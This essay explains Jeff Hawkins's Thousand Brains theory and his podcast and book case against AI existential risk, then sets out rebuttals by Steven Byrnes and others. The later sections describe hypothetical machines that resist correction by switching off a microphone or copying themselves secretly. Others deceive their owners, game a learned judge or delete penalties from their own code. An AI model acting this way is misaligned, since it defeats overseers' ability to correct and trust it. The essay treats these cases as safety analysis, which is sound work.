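# Jeff Hawkins's case against AI existential risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast

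## Hawkins, the two interviews and the Thousand Brains theory

Jeff Hawkins is an American engineer and neuroscientist who believes that intelligent machines, however capable, pose no threat to humanity's survival. He bases this view on a theory of the brain, and above all on a division between the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, and everything beneath it. He locates intelligence in the neocortex and drives and emotions in the parts below, so he thinks a machine that copied only the neocortex would have no goals of its own.

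Hawkins, born in 1957, trained as an electrical engineer. In 1986 he enrolled in biophysics at Berkeley, but the university rejected his proposal for a doctorate on a theory of the neocortex, and he returned to the computer industry. He founded Palm in 1992 and co-founded Handspring in 1998. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan, in *Palmistry* (2004), credits him with the first widely successful handheld organiser. The money and standing he gained let him return to brain research independently. He set up the Redwood Neuroscience Institute in 2002, published *On Intelligence* with the science writer Sandra Blakeslee in 2004, and co-founded the brain-research company Numenta in 2005. In his review of the book, Dayan shared many of its hunches but was still "caught between commendation and consternation".

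Lex Fridman interviewed Hawkins on his podcast in July 2019 (episode 25) and August 2021 (episode 208), in episodes both titled *Jeff Hawkins*. The first interview runs a little over two hours and is mostly about neuroscience. Hawkins also forecasts when intelligent machines will arrive, but the risk from them comes up only in the last 15 minutes. Between the two interviews, he published *A Thousand Brains* (2021). Its first part sets out the theory, its second covers machines and includes a chapter on their existential risks, and its third covers the dangers that come from people. The second interview follows the book. It spends about twelve minutes on the risk from machines, and Fridman pushes back more than he did in the first.

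An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe, and Hawkins uses the term about that strictly. In 2019 he thought it quite likely that a nuclear bomb would go off in a major city within his lifetime, but he considered that, like plague and influenza, a tragedy and not an existential threat. So when he denies that AI is an existential risk, he isn't denying that it could do a great deal of harm.

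### One circuit, many copies

The human neocortex is about the size of a dinner napkin and 2.5 millimetres thick, and it makes up 70 to 75 per cent of the brain's volume. Under a microscope it looks much the same all over. In the 1970s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle concluded from this that every region does the same basic thing, and that a visual area differs from an auditory one mainly because one connects to the eyes and the other to the ears. The repeating unit is the cortical column, a small plug of tissue that spans the full depth of the sheet. Hawkins counts about 150,000 columns in a human brain, each with some 100,000 neurons. If they all run one algorithm, then explaining what a column does would also explain vision, language and mathematics. This is a large part of why he thinks the problem is tractable.

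Besides the anatomy, Hawkins cites experiments by Mriganka Sur, who redirected input from the eyes of developing animals to a different part of the neocortex, which then became visual. In people blind from birth, the region that would normally process sight takes on other functions. Hawkins adds that the human neocortex grew very quickly in evolutionary terms, leaving little time to evolve many new circuits but plenty to copy an old one. He also says that our ancestors did not evolve to program computers.

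The rewiring results seem to be the strongest of this evidence because they show tissue doing a job it would not normally do. The similarity of the circuits is weaker evidence than Hawkins suggests, since small differences in wiring could matter a lot, and he grants that some regions have a cell type that others lack. Still, *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* (2020) lists several other research groups that have put forward the same hypothesis. The hypothesis also allows for some innate knowledge. In 2021 Hawkins accepted that people are born with some assumptions about the world, and he counted language among the things built in.

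### The coffee cup

Hawkins's explanation of what a column does starts with prediction. If the rim of a coffee cup felt soft, anyone would notice at once, so the brain must have been expecting something else. It makes such predictions constantly, for every patch of skin and retina, and we are unaware of nearly all of them. A failed prediction shows where the brain's model of the cup is wrong.

Hawkins traces the theory to a moment when he was holding a cup, with his index finger on its side, and was about to move the finger up to the rim. His brain could predict what the rim would feel like before the finger got there. The prediction required knowing that the object was a cup, where on the cup the finger was, and where it would be after the movement. The cup's position relative to his body didn't matter. Some neurons must therefore have been tracking the finger in a coordinate system fixed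 to the cup, which he calls a reference frame. Any patch of skin could have touched the cup and detected something unexpected, so every column that serves a patch of skin needs a reference frame too. The same reasoning applies to the eye, where each patch of retina sees a different part of the cup.

Neurons have no x, y and z axes, so the theory needs a mechanism. Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells*, take one from the entorhinal cortex, an evolutionarily older region that keeps track of where an animal is. A grid cell there fires at many places in a room, arranged in a triangular lattice. A group of grid cells with the same spacing can therefore fix the animal's position only within a repeating tile. Several groups with different spacings remove the ambiguity. If each group can distinguish 20 positions, ten groups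 together can distinguish about 20¹⁰, or ten trillion. When the animal moves, an internal copy of its motor commands shifts the pattern of active cells, even in the dark:

location + movement = new location

Hawkins and his co-authors propose that every cortical column has cells that work like this, but track a fingertip on a cup instead of a body in a room. Cells in one layer of the column represent the fingertip's location on the cup. Cells in another layer pair that location with what the finger feels there, and the activity of a third set stays the same while the finger explores the same cup. After enough movement, the column has a model of the whole cup, although it senses only a fingertip-sized area at a time.

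Hawkins thinks prediction happens mostly inside single neurons. A small voltage spike on one of a neuron's branches primes the cell without making it fire. If the expected input then arrives, the primed cell fires a few milliseconds early and stops its neighbours from firing.

Thousands of columns each have a model of a cup, some through touch and some through sight, which gives the theory its name. One finger exploring a cup in the dark needs several touches to identify it. A whole hand usually needs one grasp, which Hawkins explains by saying that the columns vote. Suppose the input to one column fits a cup, a soda can or a water bottle, while the input to another fits a cup, a telephone or a camera. Long-range connections link the cells that stand for the same object in different columns, so activity settles on the one object that fits the input to every column. The brain doesn't have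 to combine the separate models into a master model. People are aware only of the result of the vote, which is why they experience one cup.

A cup can also carry a printed logo, which the brain has learned elsewhere and does not need to learn again. In 2019 Hawkins and his co-authors thought the brain could store this arrangement as a single displacement, a fixed offset between positions on the logo and positions on the cup. They have since dropped that idea, because people easily learn a cup whose logo bends in the middle, and no single offset describes a bent logo. They now propose that the brain links the logo to the cup point by point.

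The theory's boldest and least supported step is its extension from physical objects, such as cups, to ideas. Hawkins argues that because the regions for language and mathematics look like the regions for touch, they must also use reference frames, and thinking must be a kind of movement through them. Proving a theorem would be finding a path from one location to another. As direct evidence, he cites a brain-imaging experiment in which people's neocortex showed grid-like activity while they thought about birds that varied in features such as neck and leg length. That is suggestive, but a set of birds that differ in a few measurable ways is already laid out like a map. In a 2024 blog post, *Thoughts on Hawkins' "A Thousand Brains"*, a programmer questions how many dimensions "democracy" or "politeness" would have. In a space with arbitrarily many dimensions, almost any thought is one step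 from any other, so describing thought as movement explains little. Hawkins told Fridman in 2019 that he did not yet fully understand this part of the theory.

### How the theory stands

Fridman introduced the 2019 episode by mentioning that critics fault Hawkins's ideas for a lack of evidence. Hawkins recalled asking James Watson and Francis Crick whether they had known the double helix was right before anyone verified it, and said he felt the same way about his own work. By 2021 he was saying that evidence for grid-like cells across the neocortex was starting to come in.

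His latest account is more guarded. In *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025, revised August 2026), Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay concede that there is still "no conclusive evidence" of object-centred reference frames in all cortical columns. They do cite encouraging results. The closest to the theory is a 2025 experiment by Yu and colleagues, who found grid-like responses in the human parietal cortex that encoded where coloured circles sat within a larger object. Nobody yet knows which layer of the cortex produces those responses, or whether they occur throughout the cortex. A decisive test is hard to run because the animal has to be awake and exploring a familiar object while the experimenter records many cells deep in the tissue, often for minutes. Hawkins and his co-authors add that failing to find grid-like cells would not refute the theory's main claims, because the cortex might build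 its reference frames in some other way. That is a fair point, but it leaves fewer ways to show the theory wrong.

Other researchers treat the theory as an open hypothesis. In *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?* (2022), Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that grid responses may well be universal in the brain, but they call their account speculative and say the function of these responses outside the hippocampal region is still unclear. *Generalized Simultaneous Localization and Mapping (G-SLAM) as unification framework* (2022) calls the idea that the hippocampal system is a template for the neocortex "not unreasonable", but expresses reservations about when a column could work this way. Hawkins now works at the Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit whose researchers are turning the theory into software. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) describes this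 software.

Hawkins's argument about risk does not depend on any of this. Even if reference frames exist in only a few regions, he could still maintain that the neocortex builds models and that motives come from elsewhere. The theory matters more for his expectations about timing.

Hawkins used to ask rooms full of neuroscientists how long it would take to understand the neocortex. The usual answer was 50 to 100 years, and some said 500, or never. In 2019 he told Fridman that machine intelligence would take under 20 years if, over the next five years or so, he could persuade other scientists that his ideas were right and get machine-learning researchers to take them up. He would not name a date if he failed, but insisted that it was "not 50 years". In 2021 he sounded even more hopeful, saying that the remaining work was engineering and, optimistically, might take a few years.

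The five years ended in 2024. Hawkins and colleagues write that today's leading AI systems rely on deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial networks by passing errors backwards through them. He had hoped to see this approach supplemented or replaced. His condition was not met, so the 20-year figure was never really tested, whatever progress deep learning has made.

### Old brain and neocortex

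Hawkins divides the brain in two, and this is the part of his theory that bears on risk and the part that annoys neuroscientists most. The old brain, his name for everything outside the neocortex, includes the brainstem, the cerebellum and the basal ganglia. It runs breathing and heartbeat, controls basic behaviours such as walking, and produces anger, hunger and lust. The neocortex, which only mammals have, handles perception and thought. In the book he gives the example of the crocodile, which cares for its young and finds its way around without a proper neocortex but shows nothing like human intelligence. He compares the neocortex to a map, whose use depends on who is holding it. In his view, whether someone is kind or a cheat depends on the rest of the brain. He accepts that the two parts interact constantly, but thinks one can understand the neocortex without understanding fear.

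Biologists object first to the word "old". Birds and reptiles, including crocodiles, have a structure called the pallium that is closely related to the mammalian neocortex, and the neuroscientist Paul Cisek traces it back to the earliest brains. The researcher Tegan McCaslin found no obvious difference in intelligence between birds and primates with equal numbers of neurons. So evolution did not simply add a thinking layer to a reptile's brain, and few in the field still defend the "triune brain" theory, which held roughly that it did. The human cerebellum and thalamus also grew along with the neocortex.

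A second objection is that language, music and the other abilities Hawkins credits to the neocortex also involve the thalamus, basal ganglia, cerebellum and hippocampus. In the 2025 version of his own theory, the thalamus, which he would count as old brain, has the essential job of rotating sensory input to fit the columns' models. Every column also has a motor output, and Hawkins and colleagues write that the movements it produces serve "a goal relative to its models". That wording fits awkwardly with his claim that a neocortex has no goals, though they may only mean goals such as moving a finger to the rim of a cup, and they do not discuss where such goals come from.

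Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher who credits Hawkins with getting him interested in brain-like AI, accepts most of the biologists' complaints but thinks Hawkins is right in spirit. He divides the brain by whether a part learns from scratch, much as an artificial network starts from random settings, rather than by evolutionary age. His learning subsystem includes the neocortex or pallium, the hippocampus, the amygdala, and parts of the basal ganglia, thalamus and cerebellum. It is useless at birth and becomes more useful with experience. The hypothalamus and brainstem belong to a second subsystem, which steers the first by supplying the drives and rewards.

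This version no longer depends on crocodiles lacking a cortex, and it counts several of Hawkins's old-brain structures as part of the learning system. It keeps his central idea that a general learning system can learn a model of the world while its motives come from somewhere else. Byrnes agrees with Hawkins on that idea but disagrees with him about whether it makes intelligent machines safe.

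## Hawkins's argument that intelligent machines pose no existential threat

Hawkins held this view years before the interviews. According to 33rd Square's *Jeff Hawkins Makes A Bold AI Claim* (2014), he told a conference that "a lot of smart people" were wrong to think self-learning machines were dangerous, and that he was far more worried about somebody making a new virus in a laboratory. In *Reverse engineering the neural cortex*, the investor Steve Jurvetson quotes a press summary of the same event, at which Hawkins told the audience that artificial intelligence is not inherently dangerous, but the ability to self-replicate is.

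His full argument has seven steps, which he spread across the two interviews and chapters 10 and 11 of *A Thousand Brains*.

### 1. A model of the world has no goals

Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, and he compares such a model to a map to argue that it has no desires. In chapter 10 of the book, he writes that a map can show the way to a town but "will not desire to go someplace". He repeated the comparison in 2021, about 67 minutes into the interview, and added that a map on its own is inert.

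To show how a model and a motive work together, Hawkins imagines a conversation in which the neocortex proposes plans and the old brain judges them. The old brain says it is hungry. The neocortex replies that it knows two places with food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live, and it expresses no preference. The old brain associates tigers with danger, so it sets off the bodily reactions of fear and may also release chemicals into the neocortex that effectively order it to drop the plan to cross the field.

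### 2. The desire to live comes from evolution

Hawkins made this point most fully on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2021, from about 58 minutes in. He said that the hummingbird in his backyard cares about its offspring, and that every living thing in some sense cares about surviving. He attributed this to evolution rather than intelligence, and argued that a machine could therefore understand the world deeply without wanting to live.

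In 2019 he had applied the same reasoning to people. He said they fear death and grieve because their genes program them to. He also said that if he failed to wake up one morning, it wouldn't matter to him, though he would worry about his wife if he knew beforehand.

Fridman responded both times by citing Ernest Becker, the anthropologist who argued in *The Denial of Death* that terror of dying underlies much of human thought. In 2021 Fridman suggested that people partly learn their attitude to death, and Hawkins replied that the desire to live is in our DNA. Fridman then said that a sense of mortality is useful for accomplishing goals, and that a system without one might get lazy. Hawkins accepted that one could argue an artificial neocortex would be useless without some motivation, but he said it would never go from understanding the world to caring whether it lived on its own accord. Fridman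 asked whether it might at least come to see itself as an agent, because that was a useful way to operate. Hawkins answered that a machine could be conscious and still have none of these desires.

Hawkins's replies are about an artificial neocortex on its own. But a system with a task is usually more likely to finish it if it continues to exist, so it may have a reason to survive that doesn't come from evolution.

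### 3. A machine has drives only if someone builds them in

Hawkins makes this claim in both interviews and in the book, and most of his case depends on it. Shortly before the two-hour mark of his 2019 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he advised engineers to "stick to the neocortex" and not to make machines that replicate or have emotions. He said the resulting machine wouldn't care whether it lived, and would be "in a trance thinking about mathematics" or busy building something on Mars.

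In 2021 his example was a smart car, which would learn its owner's habits but would not one day get tired of driving. Fridman, who has studied how cars and pedestrians interact, wondered whether driving might need something closer to human nature. Pedestrians in Manhattan, he said, glance at a car and then look away, trusting the driver not to kill them, and a car that never seemed even slightly willing to kill anyone would get nowhere. Hawkins replied that people learn this behavior, since it differs from city to city, and that a machine could learn it too. Hawkins added that he could study apes and learn something about their culture without being an ape. This seems right, since a system can model a motivation without having it.

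"My confidence comes from understanding the mechanisms I'm talking about creating," Hawkins said. When Fridman asked for his intuition a few minutes later, Hawkins objected to the word. He thinks people who worry about AI don't know how intelligence works in the brain, so they imagine something like a person or an animal, only smarter.

Hawkins compares himself to someone who builds a computer. The builder can't predict what people will do with it, and some of them will write viruses. But the builder knows the computer will never add a register (a small storage slot inside the processor) to itself, because no software can do that. Hawkins argues that, similarly, a machine won't have goals of its own unless somebody makes that happen.

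Fridman offered recommender systems as a counterexample. Engineers could understand how Twitter's early recommendation algorithm worked, he said, and still not foresee how it would change societies once millions of people used it. He asked whether an artificial neocortex that went viral could destroy the world, and Hawkins said no. Hawkins accepted that people might apply AI without understanding the consequences, and that the results could be very bad, but he didn't count this as an AI system creating an existential risk on its own.

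The register is a poor stand-in for a goal, though, because it is hardware that learning cannot alter. Hawkins writes in chapter 10 that a machine's goals could be either fixed or learned, as people learn from their society what a good life is. He also writes there that intelligent machines need goals, because nobody wants to send construction robots to Mars and find them lying in the sun all day charging their batteries. So he doesn't expect anyone to use the component without goals by itself, and whether the finished machine is safe depends on the goals its makers add.

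Hawkins also limits what he claims to know, though only in passing. He told Fridman that AI systems would not ignore people and do what they thought best, "at least not in the way I'm talking about it". His confidence applies to machines built to his own design, which he was still working out.

### 4. The real danger is self-replication

In chapter 11, Hawkins distinguishes replication, motivations and intelligence, and ranks intelligence as the most benign. Evolution gave animals their drives because animals with certain drives replicated better. A machine that doesn't copy itself doesn't evolve, he argues, so it will not suddenly develop a wish to dominate anyone. This is probably the best part of the argument, since it explains why drives are everywhere in nature but need not appear in a machine. However, it assumes that only evolution produces unintended drives.

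In 2019 Fridman raised the paperclip problem, in which someone tells a very capable machine to make as many paper clips as possible and it turns all the Earth's resources into paper clips. Hawkins answered, about 1 hour 57 minutes in, that humanity already faces this threat from bacteria. They would turn everything into bacteria if they could, they constantly change to evade our defences, and they have killed huge numbers of people. He was much more worried that a scientist would create a virus or bacterium nobody could control. He thought adding intelligence would make such a pathogen less of a threat, because intelligence would limit where it could go.

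Bacteria show that a replicator can be deadly without intelligence, but intelligence can still add to the danger. The paperclip machine is frightening because it can plan around the people who try to stop it, which no bacterium can do.

In the book, Hawkins responds to critics who raise a related objection, that indigenous peoples also felt secure until foreigners arrived with better weapons and technology. He sees some truth in this, but he blames the invaders' greed and desire for dominance, which are old-brain drives. He adds that introduced diseases killed more people than the invaders did, so "intelligence had an alibi". This defense is weaker than it sounds, because the germs crossed the ocean on ships, which intelligence made possible.

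In the 2021 interview, Fridman said that a factory that builds robots would be efficient, and that companies would be more tempted to let their products reproduce as the products became more intelligent. Hawkins said this was the thing to worry about, and his own rule was "don't ever, ever create a self-replicating system". He argued that if the temptation is real, society should regulate self-replication but still build intelligent machines, which would help people understand such risks.

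He also didn't expect anyone to build a self-replicating factory in the next hundred years, because it would have to mine its own materials, find its own energy and run the whole supply chain. When Fridman mentioned Tesla's ambition to go from raw materials to a finished car in one plant, Hawkins replied that a process with humans in it isn't really self-replicating, unless the machines somehow dupe the humans into helping.

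This reassurance applies to robots and factories. Software is much easier to copy, as Hawkins knows. His book mentions a computer virus that could bring down the internet. Protection from an intelligent program therefore has to come mostly from its not wanting to copy itself, which depends on its goals.

### 5. Goal misalignment needs two improbable things

Goal misalignment occurs when a machine pursues a goal that differs from what its makers or users want. In chapter 11 Hawkins illustrates it with Goethe's story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and doesn't know how to stop it. When he chops the broom with an axe, it becomes several brooms that fetch even more water. Hawkins argues that a machine could threaten humanity in this way only if two improbable things were both true.

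Hawkins considers a machine that accepts its first request and ignores all later ones, and asks why anyone would design it. He compares it to a self-driving car that, once given a destination, locks its doors, disconnects the steering wheel and brake pedal, and won't stop or go anywhere else. Someone could build such a car, and it might hurt people, but it would not endanger the species.

The second improbability is that the machine can commandeer enough of the world's resources to defeat every human effort to stop it. Hawkins thinks it would need to control most of the world's communications, production and transport. It might also use blackmail, for instance if people had put it in charge of nuclear weapons. But people already guard against one another in these areas. Launching a nuclear missile takes several people, and nobody controls the whole internet. He concludes that no machine can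 seize the world's resources "unless we let it", and that people must be as careful with machines as they are with each other. The second improbability therefore depends partly on policy, since it lasts for as long as people keep being careful.

The car example works only if a machine behaves as designed. People often build things that behave in ways they didn't intend, so a car could ignore its passengers even though nobody would choose to build one that did. Hawkins doesn't say how designers would check whether a learning machine has the goals they meant it to have.

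Hawkins also rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever smarter machines at an ever faster pace and might become capable enough overnight to get past human precautions. He says an artificial neocortex might think a million times faster than a brain but could not acquire knowledge a million times faster, because most knowledge comes from dealing with the world. To learn about planets around other stars, for example, astronomers had to build a new kind of telescope and collect data for years. Running a chip factory likewise takes years of practice. He also does not think any machine could surpass people at everything, since whoever makes a new discovery will at first be the only one who knows about it.

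Some of what Hawkins writes in chapter 10 counts against his argument. He grants that machines could do some mathematics, and learn from the web, extremely fast. He also describes robots that spend years learning construction, and people then copying that knowledge into a dozen other robots. The slow learning then has to happen only once. A machine could also be hard to stop without being the best at everything.

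In 2019 Fridman asked whether a superhuman physicist might be as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. Hawkins said that people already live with gaps of this kind. Very few people can follow general relativity, but Einstein gave analogies that the rest can use. This is a good answer to the fear that we won't understand a machine's discoveries, but a weaker answer to the fear that we won't understand its plans.

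### 6. Designers can build in safeguards

Hawkins uses his own car as an example, both in chapter 10 of his book and about 67 minutes into the 2021 Lex Fridman Podcast. The car responds to the pedals until it detects an obstacle he is about to hit, then brakes regardless of what he does. In the book he compares this to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first forbids a robot to harm people, and the second requires it to obey them unless that would cause harm. Hawkins wants any goals a machine has to rest on safety measures like these two. He also quotes the third law, under which a robot must protect its own existence, but he doesn't include it in that requirement, which fits his view that machines should not care whether they survive.

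Towards the end of their discussion of risk, Fridman disagreed that AI will not say no to us, since engineers would find refusal useful. Hawkins agreed. He said an intelligent machine will of course ignore commands sometimes, as his car does, because engineers programmed it to. But he doesn't expect a machine to ignore people because it has come up with its own purposes.

That distinction is sensible, but it makes safety depend on the machine recognising correctly when to ignore its users. In the previous step, Hawkins treated a machine that ignores its users as improbable, and he now expects engineers to build machines that do so in some situations. Detecting an obstacle in the road, as a car must, is simple compared with judging whether a business plan or a line of research will harm someone.

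### 7. Humanity is hard to wipe out

This step comes more from Fridman than from Hawkins. About 71 minutes into the 2021 interview, Fridman remarked that humans are very good at surviving, so killing them all would be difficult. Hawkins agreed and added, "I don't think AI systems are ever going to try to." He also writes in the book that a bad person using intelligent machines would be unlikely to kill everyone.

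Hawkins's claim that humans are good at surviving is hard to reconcile with his fear of viruses. In the same interview he said that a lot of people could engineer a virus that "could wipe out humanity". If he is right, being good at surviving doesn't protect us much. But his argument doesn't need this claim, because his confidence comes from thinking that machines will have no motive to attack people.

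### The dangers Hawkins accepts

Hawkins told Fridman in 2021 that he was worried about AI, which he called "a dangerous technology." In 2019 he had listed intelligent weapons, the spread of false beliefs and threats to privacy as dangers. In his book, he adds that people already use AI to track others and influence elections. He imagines drones that carry weapons instead of food and medicine. Because they need no human supervision, they could fly by the tens of thousands. He doubts that a ban on AI research would be practical or wise, and recommends enforceable international agreements like those on chemical weapons.

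Hawkins allows that a rogue team could, in theory, design intelligent machines that want to replicate, but he thinks this is highly unlikely and would happen slowly. When Fridman observed in 2019 that not everyone shares his faith in engineers to leave out the "stupid things", Hawkins replied that somebody could already create a bacterium resistant to every known drug, and that the world has to deal with such people whether or not it builds intelligent machines. This is a reasonable answer about malice, but it doesn't cover well-meaning engineers who make mistakes.

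### Machines as heirs to human knowledge

Hawkins also has a positive reason for wanting intelligent machines. He told Fridman in 2021 that the point of life, for him, is to acquire knowledge and understand more about the universe. Human bodies limit how far people can pursue that goal. He doesn't expect people to build a habitat on Mars themselves, but thousands of intelligent machines might do it for them, and others could travel through the galaxy. He compares these machines to children, who outlive their parents and carry on some of what their parents knew. In his view, the machines would be conscious and would represent humanity's knowledge and history without resembling humans at all.

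Fridman asked Hawkins whether he would be content for the species to vanish if its knowledge survived. Hawkins said he did not want humans to die out, but if he and Fridman were the last two people on Earth, he would feel better knowing that machines had carried human knowledge off the planet. He gave the example of the dinosaurs, which raised their young and fought to survive for tens of millions of years. Nobody would know they had existed if people had not found their bones.

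These travellers would need lasting goals, since a map alone provides no reason to go to another star. They would also be too far away for anyone to correct quickly, so their makers would have to get those goals right before the travellers left.

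## The replies of AI-risk writers

Hawkins leaves a machine's goals to its makers, and people who write about AI risk think choosing those goals is the hard part. Few of them dispute that intelligence and motivation are separate. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who accepts most of Hawkins's account of the brain, is "totally on board" with that idea.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made much the same claim in 2012 and named it the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014) gives one version of the argument, comparing an intelligent machine with a green, scaly alien. The alien presumably evolved, so it probably cares about things like food, injury and offspring, and may feel loyalty to its group if its species is social, whereas a machine need not care about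 any of these.

Hawkins could accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. He is reassured that a machine without evolved drives would have no lust for power, but AI-risk writers point out that it would have no concern for people either. The thesis can't settle the dispute because it only describes which combinations are possible, and the danger depends on which ones engineers are likely to produce.

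### A Judge that does not understand

Byrnes reviewed *A Thousand Brains* in 2021 and opened a discussion of his review on Numenta's forum, under the title *My "Thousand Brains" book review*. He thinks machines modelled on the neocortex could cause accidents as bad as human extinction, unless somebody first finds an equivalent of the control rods that Enrico Fermi devised before building the first nuclear reactor. He treats each of Hawkins's arguments as the start of a plausible safety plan, but he can't fill in the details when he tries.

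Byrnes begins with Hawkins's construction robots on Mars, which need something to score their plans as good or bad. In Hawkins's conversation about food and tigers, the old brain does this. Byrnes calls the equivalent part of a machine the Judge, and asks what code goes into it.

He argues that the Judge can't be another intelligent system that understands the world, because that system would need motives of its own and the designers would face the same problem again. So he assumes it is a fairly simple program written by people. A robot on Mars, for example, might have to build a machine that makes oxygen. If it has no lubricant for one of the machine's gears, its neocortex will start to think of ways to get some. The Judge then has to favour the promising ideas over the useless ones, even though it has no concept of a lubricant.

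Byrnes's solution is to pass value backwards along the plan. The Judge starts out scoring a finished colony as good (how it recognises one is an open question). When the neocortex imagines an oxygen machine helping to bring the colony about, the Judge stores the activity pattern for "oxygen machine" as probably good too. The gear then gets its value from the oxygen machine, and the lubricant from the gear. Eventually the Judge has a large table of scores for patterns it can't interpret. Byrnes believes the human brain does something similar, partly in the basal ganglia, and he can't see how a machine could pursue long plans without it.

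A reader of the review suggested that the Judge could be a trained neural network, which might recognise good plans without having motives. Byrnes was open to this but didn't know what it would be trained on. He has since become more sceptical, and in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026) he argues that a capable system trying to get high scores from a learned judge will end up with plans that fool the judge. (RL is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the range of human abilities.) In the discussion afterwards, he cited an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train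 KataGo. The opponent played Go badly and won by leading KataGo into serious mistakes. This is good evidence that a strong network can have weaknesses its makers never noticed, though the attackers could practise against a program that didn't learn from its defeats.

### Two ways for the goals to go wrong

The Judge's rule may not match what its makers meant. Safety researchers call this failure outer misalignment. Byrnes imagines a machine that runs an American company. The shareholders sue, and the lawyers pressure the machine's makers into giving the Judge a single rule, that a higher share price is good and a lower one is bad. For a year or two the machine makes sound business decisions. But it keeps learning, and eventually it realizes that it could hack the stock exchange and set the price to infinity. Because people would undo that, it secretly copies itself around the internet and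 prepares to get rid of them.

Byrnes admits that anyone could see this goal was dangerous, and he asks what the makers should have written instead. The Judge doesn't understand the world, so its rule will only approximate what people want, and a machine that pursues that approximation hard enough may do things nobody wants.

A member of the forum objected that the story gives one machine godlike powers and everyone else none. He said the FBI and the Defense Department would have intelligent machines too, and would use them to go after the rogue. Byrnes asked him what code he would write if he were the FBI programmer who had to make its machine follow orders in letter and spirit. The objector suggested rewarding it for each rogue machine it caught, then conceded that this had the same flaw as the share price. Rival machines therefore don't solve the problem of how to give a machine the right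 motivation. But Byrnes's question doesn't rule out that they might keep a single failure from becoming a catastrophe, if enough of them worked as intended.

In the other kind of failure, inner misalignment, the rule may be fine but the stored scores drift away from it. Byrnes's example is Hawkins himself, who describes in his book how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and who supports doing so. Evolution gave Hawkins a Judge, and he has learned to value things that lead him to work against it. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins can plan this cheerfully and still see no way for a machine to do the same to its makers. The example also weakens the comparison with a map, since a map would have no reason to thwart anything.

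Byrnes's 2026 FAQ describes a case in which the rule includes a penalty for something the machine has never done. Because the penalty has not yet affected the stored scores, it doesn't influence the machine's choices. If the machine can edit its own code, it may delete the penalty before it ever applies.

### The coffee robot

Hawkins holds that a machine will want to survive or copy itself only if someone builds in that desire. The standard reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with many different final goals would have reason to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. It is usually credited to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

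Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who wrote *Human Compatible* (2019), illustrates it with a robot that fetches coffee. In Byrnes's version, the robot wants only to fetch the coffee. Its owner walks over to ask for tea instead. The robot sees her coming, and its neocortex predicts that once the robot hears the new order, it will want only tea and will never fetch the coffee. The Judge still scores plans by whether the coffee arrives, because nobody has changed it yet, so it rejects this future just as the old brain rejects the field with the tigers. The neocortex then proposes switching off the microphone so that the robot won't hear the order and the coffee will arrive. The Judge approves that plan, and the robot carries it out.

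Nobody designed this robot to ignore later requests, and Hawkins thinks no engineer would. The obvious remedy is a better goal, such as fetching the coffee unless the owner changes her mind. Byrnes agrees, but he expects installing goals to be gradual and error-prone. If most goals lead to self-preservation, he argues, even careful people could produce such a robot through a small error. He is right to make this conditional, because a robot with a slightly wrong goal might still accept new orders.

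Hawkins had already discussed the argument at a Numenta research meeting in 2020, where he commented on Russell's book. He took the book to claim that a machine with an objective will always find a way to prevent people from stopping it. "I just find that hard to believe," he said. He said he might pursue something aggressively, but would say OK if someone asked him to stop. He couldn't see why a machine would ignore a new objective and carry on with the old one.

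Byrnes replied on the forum that "always" was too strong. To protect its goal, a machine has to plan well ahead, understand its own situation and reason across many subjects, and a machine whose goal was to do what its overseer wanted would plausibly respect an off switch. Each of these points suggests a way to avoid the problem. Safety researchers were working on all of them, but nobody had yet determined exactly what to specify or how to build it. He also thought Hawkins had the timing wrong. The machine will follow a new objective once it has one, but the danger is that it will prevent the change beforehand, much as a novelist halfway through a masterpiece would refuse brain surgery that removed the desire to write.

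Byrnes granted that people have many goals, which often conflict, but said they sometimes plan for years around one they hold strongly. He gave Hawkins's goal of understanding the brain as an example. That seems fair, since Hawkins did not give up on the neocortex when Berkeley turned down his doctoral proposal.

One of Hawkins's colleagues at the meeting proposed requiring a machine to say what it was going to do and wait for approval. Byrnes thought this would be an enormous advance if anyone could make it work. But a programmer controls things like the machine's inputs, learning settings and perhaps rewards, and Byrnes saw no way to use those to guarantee that its proposals would never be false, manipulative or missing.

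He takes a similar view of built-in safeguards. He wants them, and expects them to help most while a machine is still immature and might do harm by accident. But a simple safeguard is far less intelligent than the machine it restrains. If the machine's goals give it a reason to get around the safeguard, it will look for a way, unlike a car with an automatic brake. The safeguard then has to be unbreakable, or the machine has to want it to work, and the second option again raises the question of how to give a machine a motive.

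### Defences from Numenta's forum

The best objection to the coffee story came from a member of the forum, who wrote that he would reward a robot for pleasing him, not for making coffee. The robot would then have no reason to resist when he changed his mind. Byrnes accepted that this goal has none of the obvious problems, but asked how one would give it to a robot.

The simplest training method uses a remote control with a "good" button and a "bad" button. Byrnes pointed out that this training could give the robot any of three desires. It might want its owner's approval, and could then deceive the owner when it expected to get away with it. It might want the owner to press the "good" button, and use force to make that happen. Or it might just want the button to be pressed, in which case it wouldn't need the owner. He thought the method promising only if researchers could look inside the robot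 and see which desire it had acquired. The defence therefore answers the coffee robot example as Russell describes it, but doesn't show that anyone can build the robot that would replace it.

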